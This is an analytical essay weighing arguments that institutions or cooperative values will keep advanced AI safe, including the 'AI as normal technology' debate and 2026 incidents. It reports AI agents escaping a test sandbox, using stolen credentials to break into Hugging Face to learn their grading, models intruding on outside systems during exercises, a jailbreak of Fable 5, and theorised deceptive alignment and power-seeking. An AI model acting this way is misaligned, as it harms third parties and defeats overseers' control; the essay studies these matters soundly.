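# The case that human institutions and cooperative values will make advanced AI safe by default

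## What "safe by default" means and which argument it answers

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Pessimists think a sufficiently capable misaligned AI could take control of the world from people or kill them. People who call AI "safe by default" accept that it may become very capable, and many accept that it may not share human goals. They still expect no catastrophe, because they think ordinary commerce, law and social life will keep it in check without any special effort to align or restrain it. The research group AI Impacts used a version of the phrase in the title *Interviews on plausibility of AI safety by default*, from a 2019 project in which it asked several thinkers about reasons for optimism.

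"Safe by default" refers to two different arguments. Some sceptics say that law, markets, property, regulation and rivalry among AIs will restrain an AI whatever its goals. Others think that intelligent agents living among other agents tend to become cooperative, so AIs will come to hold social values like ours.

Suppose a furniture maker hands its purchasing to an AI agent. The owner wants good timber at a low total cost, but the developers trained the agent by scoring it on the discount it obtained off each supplier's list price, because discounts are easy to count. The agent came to aim for large nominal discounts. It now favours suppliers that inflate their list prices, and it buys more timber than the workshop needs. This is only a nuisance. The dispute is over what happens when agents with aims like this become far more capable.

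### The argument for misalignment risk

Versions of the argument differ mainly in how finely they cut it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, use two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses three and then looks for holes in each ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or whole future). The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2022 version, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lays out in a table, has more steps, including one about dates. Four premises are enough to show where the sceptics get off:

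1. Some advanced AIs will pursue goals.
2. Some of those goals will differ from ours, badly enough to conflict with them.
3. Most goals give an AI reason to gain power and to resist correction.
4. Some AIs with such goals will be strong enough to succeed.

If all four are true, people lose control of the future to AIs whose aims they do not share.

The case for the first premise is largely commercial, since firms buy agents so that they can state an objective and leave the planning to the machine. Grace adds that training may produce goal-directed systems even if nobody intends to build them, and that a system with inconsistent preferences has some reason to make them more consistent, which would push it towards pursuing a single goal.

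The second premise rests on the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) defined in *The Superintelligent Will* as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. An AI could be highly intelligent in this sense and still lack whatever faculty grasps moral facts, even if there are moral facts that every fully rational being would obey. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold very complex motives, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

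Philosophers dispute the thesis, but even if it is true, it does not establish the pessimist's second premise. Bostrom says explicitly that it concerns what is logically possible. To argue from what can happen to what will happen, the pessimist needs a claim about how developers actually make AIs. Grace's reconstruction includes several. Nobody knows how to specify human goals exactly. Training may also instil goals the trainers did not intend, as it did with the furniture maker's agent. And a goal can be useful for a while and disastrous later. For example, an AI that maximises a company's revenue might enrich the company until the AI had enough influence to pursue revenue at society's expense.

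Bostrom supports the third premise with the instrumental convergence thesis, which is unrelated to the hope that values converge. Some means help with almost any end, so agents with very different final goals will probably seek the same means. He names five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming smarter, getting better technology, and acquiring resources. The purchasing agent will record more discounts if nobody retrains it, if its spending limit goes up, and if it has some hold over the suppliers' price lists, so it has reason to seek all three without any ill will. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI, say in *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the danger is indifference, not malice. They add that a superintelligence would want to share the world's resources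 with as few rivals as possible, and that a coalition of superintelligences would likewise not want to share with newcomers.

Bostrom acknowledges that an agent competing with others of similar power may not benefit from grabbing resources, and he writes that strategic considerations complicate the picture "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". An agent might also rewrite its own final goals so that partners could trust it to keep a bargain. Both exceptions describe an AI living among others that it cannot dominate, which is the situation both kinds of sceptic expect. But he warns against relying on good behaviour that is merely useful to the agent, because its conduct would change at once if it came to expect more from destroying humanity than from cooperating.

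Grace describes two ways the fourth premise could come true. Superhuman AI might overpower people quickly, perhaps after a burst of self-improvement, or it might gain money and influence over years until little was left for anyone else.

### Where the two sceptics disagree with it

Institutional sceptics can grant the first two premises, but they deny the fourth and often part of the third. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a chain from capability to power to loss of control. Pessimists assume that very capable AIs will get power, so they try to correct the AIs' goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep capable AIs from getting dangerous power. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone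 trusted it with something important.

In the furniture maker's case, this predicts limited damage. The agent has a spending limit, someone in accounts compares its invoices with market prices, the warehouse fills up with timber, and the owner replaces the agent. Economists call this general situation a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another whose interests differ and who cannot watch everything. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher and himself an optimist, reports in *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* that the economist Robin Hanson thinks the losses in such cases tend to be bounded even when the agent is smarter than the person it serves. Shah replied that this seemed "crazy" for perfectly rational agents, and that he had looked for supporting papers and had not found many.

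Grace argues both that misaligned AIs could not gain dangerous power and that they would not use it. Power depends on intelligence, but also on money, allies, legal standing and trust, which people can withhold from an AI. Taking over the world would also require so much effort and so many resources that it would not be worthwhile for most goals. In her example, AIs try to maximise Amazon's market share while staying broadly within the law. People end up buying far too much from Amazon, but killing everyone is never the AIs' best strategy. She adds that the argument for AI risk applies fairly well to corporations, which seek power and pursue goals that are not quite ours, yet most people do not think corporations will end the world. A pessimist can answer that corporations consist of people and are not very clever, but then the argument for AI risk needs a premise that mentions those facts.

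How reassuring this is depends on how much more capable AIs become than people. Cappelen and colleagues, replying to critics, doubt that people could deter vastly more powerful AIs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people working with AI to stay about as capable as AI alone, so they deny that such a gap will open. Much of the disagreement about institutions is therefore about how capable AI will become relative to people.

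Sceptics who expect values to converge deny the second premise, or at least the part about conflict. They need not claim that training always works, and can agree that the purchasing agent wants discounts its owner does not care about. But they expect that an agent that has learned to deal with suppliers, colleagues and other AIs will also have learned to care about honest dealing. It would admit that the list prices were inflated, refuse to bribe anyone, and tolerate retraining.

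The two predictions differ if the auditor leaves. An institutional sceptic would expect the waste to grow and perhaps turn into fraud, while someone who expects convergence would expect the agent to behave much as before. Either argument could be sound even if the other failed, and evidence for one often doesn't support the other. For example, catching an AI stealing shows that a bank's controls work, but if anything it counts against the idea that AIs become decent on their own.

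The existing surveys of scepticism deal with both arguments briefly. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) sorts 35 named objections into six classes, listing "Superintelligence is Benevolence" among the ethical objections and "AI Regulation Will Prevent Problems" among the miscellaneous ones. He argues that the orthogonality thesis directly refutes the hope for benevolence. But the thesis is only about what is possible, so it rebuts the view that intelligence guarantees kindness without rebutting the view that social life usually produces it. Against regulation, he cites the poor record of laws on hacking, viruses and spam. Those laws did have a poor record, but email survived spam, and Narayanan and Kapoor credit much of the protection against fraudulent email to filters and similar defences, which have improved over decades. Legislation can therefore fail without institutions in the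 broad sense failing too.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, extend the survey and classify sceptics by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which rather presumes that the sceptics are wrong. They separate denialists, who dismiss the danger, from sceptics, who admit some risk but doubt its extent. They place the hope for benevolent AI under "Giving Up on Even Trying & Large Assumptions of Faith", where they discuss the argument that AIs will treat us as grown children treat their parents, because we made them. They reply that this attributes human gratitude to a machine. That is a fair objection to the analogy, but it leaves open whether repeated dealings with others could produce cooperative values in some other way. Readers on LessWrong, discussing *Yampolskiy on AI Risk Skepticism*, correctly complained that the earlier survey calls deniers wrong because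 they contradict the consensus, then calls the consensus of AI researchers irrelevant because facts are not decided by vote. Both surveys are more useful for listing the objections than for testing them.

### Three other doubts

Some people are relaxed about AI for reasons that have nothing to do with institutions or cooperation.

One reason is that advanced AI is far off. This is a claim about timing that disputes none of the four premises, so someone could accept it and still expect disaster eventually. The furniture maker's agent would remain a clumsy tool for a long time. Yampolskiy replies that making AI safe may take even longer than making it powerful.

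Others doubt the first premise, that AIs will have goals in the sense that matters. Grace contrasts a utility maximiser, which always does whatever best serves some fixed measure, with systems she calls weak pseudo-agents, which tend to bring about a result without searching for new ways to get it. Her example is a house-tidying machine made of a huge number of if-then rules. Purchasing software built this way would reorder timber well enough but would not devise a plan to take over a supplier. She suspects buyers may often prefer such systems because a maximiser is hard to use safely, which makes her doubt somewhat similar to the institutional one.

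The view that alignment is technically easy is the doubt most easily confused with convergence, because both deny the second premise. On the first view, the engineers choose the right goal and succeed in giving it to the agent, which ends up with the goal of good, cheap timber. Someone who expects convergence expects tolerable behaviour even where the engineers failed to do this. Grace gives a reason to take the first view seriously. An older worry held that leaving one item, such as our dislike of boredom, out of a list of human values would ruin the outcome. She observes that image generators learn what faces look like from examples and almost never leave out the nose.

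Most of the optimists AI Impacts interviewed were closer to the engineering view, though not entirely. Bergal (2020), in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, found that their optimism often came from expecting progress to be gradual and people to fix problems as they found them. She was struck by how little of the reasoning was technical. She thought economists or sociologists might be better able to answer whether AI researchers will stop and repair a broken system or patch it and ship it again.

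### Three readings of "by default"

Read literally, "by default" means with no effort at all, so nobody checks what the purchasing agent learned or audits it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that releasing "prepotent" AI this way would probably kill us. Prepotent AI is, roughly, AI that could transform the Earth as much as humanity has and that people could not stop. Most possible states of the Earth cannot support human life, and without safety work such an AI would probably bring about one of them. The argument assumes an AI that people cannot stop, so it does not answer an institutional sceptic who doubts that there will be one. It does bear on convergence, because only someone who strongly believed in convergence would expect safety in that case.

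A more common reading of "safe by default" allows for the ordinary effort that customers, courts and insurers already demand. In the best-known estimate for this reading, Shah put the chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe at around 90% "without additional intervention by longtermists". Longtermists give great weight to the far future and have done much of the early work on AI safety. His estimate still leaves about a 10% chance of catastrophe, and he was far more worried about a world in which AI leaps ahead suddenly. In the interview, which Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, his default was a world where the safety field vanished but its past work and the conscientious AI researchers remained. Ordinary and special effort are harder to tell apart once AI companies employ safety teams. A workable test is whether a company would pay for the work if it cared only about its customers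 and its legal liability.

The most cautious sceptics take "default" to mean present institutions, once strengthened. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that market forces will do most to keep people in control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, but they want regulation to back this up. They concede that with social media the market did not align profit with public benefit and regulators were slow. Narayanan's assessment of readiness for catastrophic risks, on a slide in *AI Normal Technology*, is "We have work to do but we're on track." This position is sensible, but strictly it is no longer a claim about the default, since it depends on legislators acting. It is also harder to refute, because if institutions fail, its defenders can always say that they needed more strengthening. The claim therefore means little until someone specifies how much strengthening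 is needed and by when.

### Three readings of "safe"

"Safe" is just as elastic. It can mean that people survive, that they keep their property, or that they keep control.

Pessimists differ about which loss they have in mind. Carlsmith counts humanity's permanent loss of power as a catastrophe even if no one dies. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as an open takeover by a superintelligence, from an accumulative one, in which smaller harms weaken economic and political structures until a shock makes them collapse permanently. An argument that rules out a sudden takeover may do nothing to rule out this gradual path. Narayanan and Kapoor are more concerned about slow harms, such as the concentration of power and the decline of the free press, than about a takeover, but they consider these harms unlikely to be existential.

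The two sceptical arguments also tend to imply different kinds of safety. If institutions keep working, people keep control, or at least their property. People could also live comfortably in a world run by AIs that merely turn out to be kind. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cite Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's picture of this outcome, in which humans are the family pets. The furniture maker's owner might be well and still collecting dividends from a firm where no person understands the purchasing any more. Whether she has kept control depends on whether she can still switch the agent off.

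## The argument that institutions control how AI is deployed

Narayanan and Kapoor made the fullest case for institutional control in *AI as Normal Technology*, their Knight First Amendment Institute essay of April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform society, but over decades. They accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely. They are optimistic because much has to happen between an AI becoming able to do something and anyone letting it do that.

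### From capability to power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Since humanity's power has never come from the unaided brain, Narayanan and Kapoor compare advanced AI with people who also have AI.

A capable AI has no bank account, password or factory until somebody gives it one or it takes one, and Narayanan and Kapoor want society to intervene at that point. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a follow-up on their newsletter, they add that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a purchasing agent that doubled its own intelligence would still have the same spending limit.

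Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, similarly argues that an AI needs chips, electricity and machinery before it can do much in the world. He adds that an AI that practises medicine or trades shares comes under the existing rules for those activities.

However, a sufficiently capable AI might take power that nobody gave it, for example by stealing credentials or talking an official into changing a rule. The distinction between capability and power is sound, but it protects people only if the ways of turning capability into power are slow, visible or well guarded. The rest of the argument is meant to show that they are.

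### Trials before trust

The first safeguard is staged adoption, in which organisations give a system important work only after it has done minor work reliably. A robot that steals paperclips would be taken out of use long before anyone let it run a factory.

Self-driving cars fit this pattern. They took more than two decades to develop because each round of practice on real roads had to be safe enough to permit the next. By contrast, AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to be as slow as it was for cars wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

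Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a tool that the health software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. They use the case to explain why hospitals are slow to adopt complex models, but the tool had passed its internal tests, and people discovered the fault only once it was in use. Discovering a fault this way is tolerable when it shows up quickly and someone can withdraw the product, but much less so when the first serious failure is irreversible.

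Proponents of this argument would manage deployed systems with controls that fall between trusting them completely and having a person approve every action. They think requiring approval for every action usually leads the person to approve without checking, or loses out to a cheaper, less safe arrangement. They prefer audits, alarms for unusual behaviour, reversible actions, and "least privilege", a computer security rule that gives each user only the access a task requires. They also favour circuit breakers, which halt a system when it crosses a set threshold. Financial regulators introduced new ones after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.

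### Why companies would take the trouble

Narayanan and Kapoor think companies will keep AI under control mostly for their own benefit, since a badly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. Grace offers some anecdotal support. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in ways nobody foresaw, and she expects buyers of AI to feel the same. She also expects them to buy AI with more autonomy than is good for society, because some of the harm will fall on other people.

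That last problem is an old one. American garment factories, meatpackers, mines and steamboat operators have all competed by neglecting safety. They could do this because much of the harm fell on workers and customers, who had trouble judging the danger in advance. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the companies stopped competing this way when regulation made them pay for the harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor's modern example is again the self-driving car. Waymo deployed cautiously and has the best safety record. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla, which critics accuse of using its customers as testers, was facing lawsuits and regulators but was still in business. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped cause success, and they say regulation played a "small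 but helpful" part. Four companies are a small sample, and regulation's part seems larger than they suggest, since they also say that losing its licence was a big reason Cruise fell behind. The example is better evidence that regulated markets reward safety than that markets alone do.

Their own explanation of why social media went differently shows where the business argument fails. After a crash, investigators can usually trace the harm to a vehicle and its maker, whose reputation suffers at once, whereas researchers still disagree about what social media feeds do to people. Transport has also had a century to develop safety standards. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Harm from misalignment could be easy or hard to trace. The furniture maker will notice a warehouse full of surplus timber, but she may never notice that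 her agent has been favouring suppliers who make its measured results look better.

They recognise two further limits. First, a company might be so large that it could bring down civilisation before it went bankrupt. They answer that such concentration of power is the bigger problem, and they want policy to prevent it. Second, they leave out military AI, which they say involves secret capabilities and needs separate study.

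The argument leaves out military AI, which is a large exception. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, names the military as one of the three adopters that matter most, along with governments and the AI laboratories. It points out that the US Defense Department had just signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. Armed forces buy weapons because they are dangerous, and fear of a rival gives them a reason to skip trials. Even if the rest of the argument is right, it applies only to civilian AI.

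### Downstream defences

Some dangerous systems will get through anyway, and for these Narayanan and Kapoor rely on downstream defences, which are protections outside the AI model. They developed the idea for deliberate misuse. Suppose a fraudster asks one AI to collect employees' public details and another to write them persuasive emails. Each request is innocent on its own, and only the fraudster's own program combines them into an attack, so nothing in the email request shows whether it is for fraud or marketing. It therefore makes sense to put the main protection where the attack arrives, in email filters, browsers and operating systems. For biological weapons, they would screen orders for dangerous materials.

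Proponents expect the same defences to work against misaligned AI, which makes the proposal attractive. A well-secured power station keeps out intruders whatever their goals, so nobody has to work out an AI's goals first. Defenders can also use AI to find holes in their own systems before attackers do.

The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is near human ability, but doubts that they would hold against a much smarter AI. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who sorts all adversaries into Mossad and not-Mossad. A good password is enough against an ordinary criminal but will not stop a determined intelligence service. That is why spy agencies also check that their own staff are loyal, which is a kind of alignment.

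I don't think either side has an argument here that should move the other.

 

Each is right about the adversary it assumes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect no great gap between AI and the people using it, so they can write in the guide that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

### The comparison with corporations

Grace's comparison with corporations is the best historical support for the institutional argument. Large companies can do things no individual can, such as build an airliner, and they lobby against rules that would restrain them. Yet law, competition and taxes keep them tolerable most of the time.

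Grace also argues that an AI's values need not match ours, provided they are close enough for ordinary incentives to keep its behavior acceptable. Particularly evil people, she says, mostly do nothing very objectionable, because it isn't in their interests. She adds that the range of values for which this works is probably narrower for more capable creatures.

But the pessimist's reply that corporations consist of people is a strong one, because many of the restraints on corporations depend on that fact. A board that decided to poison a town would need chemists, drivers and accountants, some of whom would refuse, resign or call the police. Courts can imprison directors. A company also acts only as fast as its people can make decisions, and it cannot make a thousand copies of its best manager. A company staffed by AIs might keep the profit motive and lose all of these restraints. The comparison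 is therefore good evidence that people can live with powerful agents whose goals differ from theirs when those agents need human cooperation, but weak evidence about agents that don't need it.

### Systems that behave well only during trials

Staged adoption catches the paperclip robot because the robot does not hide what it is doing, but it would not catch a deceptively aligned AI. An AI that understood its situation could buy the paperclips and keep behaving well until it had enough power to misbehave. Its long record of good conduct would then be very weak evidence that it was safe, yet that record would persuade people to give it more access.

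Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they call it an engineering problem and think defenders have several advantages. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, which no employer can do with an employee. Better AI also helps to detect deception, and downstream defences remain in place if detection fails. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the value of examining a model's internal workings depends on how developers design the system and how much they invest in understanding it.

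Banks have dealt with a human version of this problem for centuries. An embezzler may work honestly for years before being allowed to sign cheques, so banks don't rely on an employee's record. They require two signatures, rotate staff and limit how much money one person can move. Similar controls on AI would hold up against deceptive alignment much better than staged adoption would, provided the second signature didn't come from another copy of the same AI. But these controls limit how much trust a good record can earn, whereas staged adoption adds trust at each step as the record grows. The argument would be stronger if its defenders said where the steps should end.

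### AI inside the laboratory

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's risks arise mainly when people deploy it, so they worry less about how fast laboratories develop it. The AI Futures Project replies that laboratories also deploy AI, and that they use their newest models immediately, are very good at using them, and face little regulation.

An incident that became public in July 2026 supports the critics on this point. OpenAI was testing hundreds of AI agents on computer-security tasks in what it believed was an isolated environment. The agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, looking for information about how OpenAI was grading them. According to WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026), OpenAI said the agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, and that it had reduced their guardrails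 for the test. This happened before any customer had adopted the agents, and so before staged adoption had begun.

Outside checks at that stage are weak. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) warns that US state laws may be poorly equipped for such events and that the European duty to report them has important limits. According to The New Indian Express's *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but its testing period has reportedly shrunk from five weeks to five days.

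Still, the incident fell well short of a takeover. Scientific American described the disclosed damage as limited. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* (2026) notes that the agents kept running on OpenAI's own computers and did not try to copy themselves elsewhere, so someone could eventually have shut them down. The same essay predicts that later agents will not have that weakness.

Kapoor and Narayanan responded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), their longest piece on safety since the original essay. They present it as a middle ground between the cybersecurity community and the AI safety community, which has largely treated these incidents as a crisis for alignment. Their framework can accommodate the incident as a failure of containment. The incident fits less well with the claim that risk begins at deployment, because testing a system that can reach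 other people's computers is already deployment in the relevant sense.

A bigger worry is that AI inside a laboratory could speed up AI research until the laboratory had a system far beyond human ability that no outsider had examined. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that self-improvement would not remove the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. But they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one.

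### Adoption without review

Staged adoption also requires someone to control the stages, and the AI Futures Project argues that chatbots have often bypassed the people who were supposed to do so. Its members cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions, mostly without a hospital committee having chosen it. They think Narayanan and Kapoor have studied the most cautious adopters, while the boldest will determine how quickly AI is adopted. In July 2025, for example, the chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X after an untested update. It went offline only briefly and millions of people kept asking it questions, although the paperclip robot was expected to be withdrawn for misbehaving.

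Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to a tool differs from relying on it. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for chores such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Malpractice law and professional codes still apply to those who do. They also report that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), from the newsletter How to Think About Technology, broadly agrees with them and calls the adoption of generative AI normal to the point of being boring.

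The headline figures probably exaggerate how deeply most people depend on AI. But catastrophic risk depends less on the average user than on the most reckless organisation with access to something important, and averages don't describe that organisation.

Narayanan has another reason to expect people to stay involved. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), he divides software work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes checking it and answering for it. He says AI now writes most of the code, but engineers still do the other two parts, which have grown. His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, asked whether companies designed around AI from the start might do without engineers. That worry is reasonable, and a milder version is that an engineer may remain answerable for code she no longer has time to read, making her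 the rubber stamp that Narayanan and Kapoor warned about.

### Is catastrophic misalignment "speculative"?

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. By a speculative risk, they mean one where the true risk may be zero and research might show that it is. The asteroid YR4 was a risk of this kind. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it was on course. Nuclear war in the next decade is not speculative in this sense, because no comparable measurement will settle whether it will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from.

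The AI Futures Project finds the distinction incoherent because forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and another quarter were above 40%. Undiscovered facts, such as a leader's secret plans, could change those estimates just as research could change the estimates for AI. The Project grants that AI is the harder case, but only by degree. It adds that in early March 2020, predicting a global pandemic still required unproven assumptions, and waiting for proof was a mistake.

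The critics are right about the distinction. Their charge that Narayanan and Kapoor are in effect ignoring the risk is less fair, because the two want governments to fund research on AI risks and to strengthen defences that would help whichever side is correct. They oppose restricting access to powerful AI because of a danger that might not exist. But the asteroid is an odd example to use when arguing that a risk deserves lower priority. Astronomers responded to a 2% chance of impact by measuring until they had an answer, and nobody has yet done the equivalent for AI.

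### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They reason that much of the remaining error in such tasks comes from chance, which no amount of intelligence can remove. The prediction matters because an AI that could foresee events far better than anyone else, or talk people into almost anything, could gain power that people meant to withhold.

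The AI Futures Project agrees that forecasting has a ceiling but sees no reason for it to be at the human level. In 1980, people would have put it at the level of professional pundits, but selected "superforecasters" later beat the pundits, and teams then beat the superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that they never thought the ceiling was fixed, and that better data and tools, including AI, also raise human performance. They claim that forecasting isn't like chess, where a huge amount of computation gives a machine a decisive advantage.

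This reply makes the prediction harder to refute. If an AI beat the best human team, a defender could give the team the AI and declare a draw, even if the people contributed nothing. The original wording allows the team only simple tools, and a fair test should keep that limit.

Persuasion is harder to test, because an ethical experiment can't ask people to do themselves serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise an earlier study in which subjects only reported whether they believed a claim or, at most, gave up a £20 bonus to charity. Results from such experiments, whether alarming or reassuring, are weak evidence of whether an AI could persuade an engineer to give it access to a data centre.

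Neither prediction is certain enough to support much of the argument, and the Hugging Face break-in suggests that they matter less than both sides think. The agents got in using stolen credentials and a software flaw, without having to forecast an election or persuade anyone.

### Who builds the defences

In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson again raised the question of whether AI is normal. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, he accepted that its economic effects had so far been ordinary but thought its dangers might justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), which separates the two halves of their position more clearly than before. Slow adoption explains why jobs change slowly, but it doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker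 doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. For the same reason, it must also fail to protect against a misaligned AI that behaves like an attacker, as OpenAI's agents did.

Safety then depends mostly on downstream defences. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting AI models would gain only a few months, since freely downloadable models are not far behind the best closed ones. They would put the effort into resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They cite computer security as a precedent. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and defenders caught up through better software, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers.

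They write, "We don't think the AI transition will be smooth by default", and they name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended. They call the US government's record on resilience "underwhelming" and blame a policymaking process with too many points where someone can block action. By their own account, the safety they expect depends on governments doing much work that most have not yet done.

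## How well institutions have restrained AI so far

If the argument for institutional control is right, then as AI systems become more capable, the institutions around them should catch problems and stop them before they become catastrophes. By late 2026 there was enough of a record to check this, at least for the systems that existed by then.

The absence of a catastrophe so far proves little by itself about how well institutions restrain AI, since AI may have been too weak to cause one under any rules. It is more useful to examine particular episodes and ask whether anyone noticed the harm, whether those who noticed had the power to act and did so in time, and whether the restraint lasted when a competitor stood to gain from ignoring it. Failing any one of these tests can make an institution useless.

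### Whether anyone notices

The UK government's AI Security Institute is a good example of an institution noticing a problem. In 2026 it gave a hacking exercise to Mythos 5, one of the most capable models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and its usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute published its findings on August 4 and no longer allows internet access as standard in such tests.

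Anthropic was slower with its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models got into outsiders' computer systems. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on July 30. The fourth, which dated from January, came to light in August, after staff assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a batch that the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

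One break-in went unnoticed for about seven months and surfaced partly because an outsider was about to read the files. A fault in Anthropic's screening for chemical and biological weapons lasted even longer, eleven months, before the company disclosed it, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of a 186-page company document.

People can also notice an incident and misjudge it. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its break-ins were best understood as the result of the misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from that account.

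All of these faults eventually became public. A government institute set up to test AI found one group of break-ins, and a company's safety staff found the other. This supports the cautious version of the institutional argument, which relies on strengthened institutions, more than the version that relies on ordinary customers and courts.

### Whether anyone can act

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could take a leading AI model off the market in an evening.

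On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order asking for a voluntary framework under which companies would share their most advanced models with the government before release. The order explicitly created no licensing requirement. Then researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, Anthropic's most advanced public model, so that it would perform hacking tasks it was supposed to refuse. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says that Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Because the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone.

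Two weeks later, the government let selected American firms and agencies use Mythos 5 again, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models.

The intervention affected a competitor too. On June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad release on July 8. For a few weeks, at least, restraining one company did not simply hand the lead to another, as pessimists often fear it will.

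It is much less clear whether the government chose the right target. Anthropic said that models already on the market could do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on formal testing or an agreed threshold. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts, so outsiders could not tell how much the decision was motivated by safety.

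The legal basis was also weak. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that export controls govern goods, software and technical information that cross a border, while a model like Fable stays on American computers and answers questions from abroad. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the same administration had rescinded a rule in May 2025 that would have covered the models themselves. The legal publication Just Security had argued that courts would quickly block any compulsory permit scheme not authorized by statute. The dispute over Fable ended in a private agreement, which leaves the next company little guidance.

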